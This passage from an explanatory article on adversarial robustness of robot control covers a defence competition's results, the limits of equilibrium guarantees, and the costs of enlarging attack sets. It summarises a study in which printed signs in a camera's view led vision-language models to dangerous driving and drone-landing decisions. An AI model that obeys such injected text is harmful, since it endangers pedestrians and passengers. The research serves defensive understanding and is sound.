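The defended robot completed 21% of its walks under attack and the undefended robot 25%, so overall the defence did not help. The defended robot completed 11 of the 90 walks with attacks that had stopped the undefended robot, but failed 16 of the 30 with attacks that had not. Some of those failures may be due to chance, since each attack ran only once without a defence, but some attacks may have worked only because there was a defence to exploit. Without the undefended walks for comparison, all 25 walks that the defended robot completed could have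 been mistaken for successful defences. The 18 successful drives may also include some that would have succeeded without a defence.

The final defence is not an equilibrium strategy either. The score was zero-sum, with the defender gaining 1 point for reaching the goal, losing 1 for a crash and getting nothing for a timeout. But each side wrote one program in response to the opponents it had just seen, much as the robot and the camera did in the two-route game. Nobody computed a mix of programs, and 40 minutes of coding is not guaranteed to produce a best response. New attackers also got no time to study the final defence. The defender did not have to keep beating old attacks, and Benaharon and colleagues say that future versions need tests against them. They conclude that the responses "do not establish sustained robustness". Each half of the study is a single run of eight generations.

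### A printed sign

Some recent robots use vision-language models, which take in both images and text, to interpret a scene and decide what to do. These models can read signs in the camera's view, so an attacker could try to instruct the robot with a sign, without touching the robot or its software. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack.

One target was DriveLM, a research system that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about images from a car's cameras and then chooses an action such as braking or turning. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the sign produced the attacker's chosen action in 81.8% of tests. The attack worked about as well on images that Burbano and colleagues had kept aside while designing the signs. The table gives the percentage of those images on which the model gave the attacker's chosen answer:

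| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a driving action | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Choosing a roof for an emergency landing | 0.0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Identifying a police car from a drone | 0.0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |

InternVL, a smaller open model, produced the driving answer the attacker wanted on a third of the images even without a sign, so the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points. In some cases GPT-4o's output correctly mentioned the pedestrians on a crossing but still gave driving on as the decision.

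The driving tests used still images from recorded city drives, so they involved no moving cars or collisions. Burbano and colleagues simulated complete drone landings. Without a sign, the drone always chose the safer roof, but with one it chose the dangerous roof in 92% of runs. They also printed signs and photographed them with a small robot car's camera. GPT-4o then output a command to proceed towards an obstacle in 88% to 93% of cases, depending on the sign's position, compared with 4% without a sign.

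DriveLM is a research model that no car on sale uses, and results on such models can overstate the danger to commercial ones. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tried published attacks on the sign readers in commercial vehicles. Some worked every time against particular functions, but overall they succeeded much less often than the academic results suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store the locations of signs they have detected. However, those attacks targeted sign recognition rather than a model that follows written instructions. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested misleading text on 12 vision-language models for use in wearable devices, some of them newer than GPT-4o. The attack's success varied widely between models, and navigation was among the tasks where it worked best.

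The attacks in these studies involved writing to the robot, which none of the games in the earlier sections allowed. In those games, an adversary could close gaps, push a car's controls, falsify numerical readings or steer other vehicles. None of the models in these studies had trained against an adversary, so the results do not show that game-theoretic training fails.

### Why the guarantee stops at the attack set

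If $\pi_1^*$ is the agent's equilibrium policy in a zero-sum game with attack set $B$ and value $v$, then

$$u_1(\pi_1^*, b) \ge v \quad \text{for every attack } b \text{ in } B.$$

The calculation covers only attacks in $B$, so it does not bound the agent's return against any other attack. Longer training does not help, since it only brings the policy closer to an equilibrium of the same game.

The two-route game illustrates the gap. Suppose it also has a third route, which costs 12 and can't be tampered with. The robot has no reason to use it, because tossing a coin between the other two guarantees an average cost of 10. Now suppose an attacker uses a false sign instead of the camera, adding a detour of 20 to both the short and the long route. The coin-tossing robot's average cost rises to 25, even though its exploitability in the original game is still zero.

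In *ASGARD* (2026), Salehi and Pattabiraman measured a gap of this kind in drone controllers. They tested ARMOR, a controller trained to withstand false sensor readings, against an attacker who instead altered the commands sent to the motors. With one of the four commands corrupted, ARMOR completed 50% of its missions, compared with 40% for a controller with no such training. With all four corrupted, both failed every mission. Their own system adds a small network that corrects the commands before they reach the motors, and it completed 95% of missions with one command corrupted and 67% with all four. But they exclude attacks on the sensors, and an attacker who could alter the commands after the correction would presumably get past it. Neither controller came from equilibrium training, but a policy that did would also be vulnerable to kinds of attack it had not trained against.

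Training an agent to resist one kind of attack can make it less robust to other changes. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) found that, across a wide range of settings, policies trained to resist small, bounded changes to their observations handled natural changes worse than ordinary policies did.

### What it costs to enlarge the attack set

One fix is to add the missing attack and train again. In the example, a robot that prepares for both the false sign and the camera should always take the third route, which guarantees a cost of 12, far better than 25. But the cost is also 12 on days when nobody attacks, up from an average of 5, and when the only attacker has a camera, up from 10. As the set of attacks grows, the guarantee can only get weaker or stay the same, because the opponent keeps all its old options.

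*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that this caution can be excessive because the hardest environments dominate a robust policy's behaviour, even when they are unlikely or the agent could quickly rule them out. It proposes computing several policies in advance, each suited to some of the possible environments, and choosing among them as the agent learns about its surroundings. This suits an environment that is merely unknown, but a patient attacker could behave harmlessly until the robot switched to a less cautious policy.

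Another approach is to fit the set to data, as *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) does for planning problems in general. The paper describes the same dilemma, in which a large set leads to overly pessimistic decisions and a small one may leave out what actually happens. Past data can show how much friction or traffic usually varies, but they are much less useful for predicting an attacker, who can do something that has never happened before.

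Larger sets also take more computation. An opponent that can combine 32 camera placements with 50 places for a false sign has 1,600 possible combinations. A learning adversary then has more to search and may miss the worst attacks, as the less restricted attackers of Liang and colleagues did. A larger set may therefore give the agent weaker opponents. An adversary that does find the worst attacks may make the task unsolvable, a danger that *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes.

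The shape of the uncertainty set matters as well as its size. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example with a good state and a bad one. From the start state, one action leads to the good state with an unknown probability $p$, and the other with probability $1-p$. An agent that picks between them by tossing a coin reaches the good state half the time, whatever $p$ is. If the opponent could choose the probabilities for each action separately, as is usually assumed, it could make both actions lead to the bad state, and the agent would have no guaranteed chance of reaching the good one.

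Other efficient methods let the opponent make one joint choice per state, which is enough for this example but can't represent a limit on the whole map. Without some structure of this kind, the problem is much harder to solve. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) avoids this difficulty by replacing a complicated set of possible attacks with larger, simpler sets that contain it. The guarantees still hold, but simpler sets include more attacks that can't happen, and the agent has to prepare for those too.

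Nobody has a list of printed-text attacks to add. A designer could instead make the robot ignore all writing, which would remove the attack without any training. Burbano and colleagues object that a robot on a public street sometimes needs to obey a stranger's sign, such as one held up by a road worker. They argue that the robot must judge whether an instruction suits its situation and task. To turn that into a game, a designer would have to specify which signs an attacker may show and when the robot should obey them.
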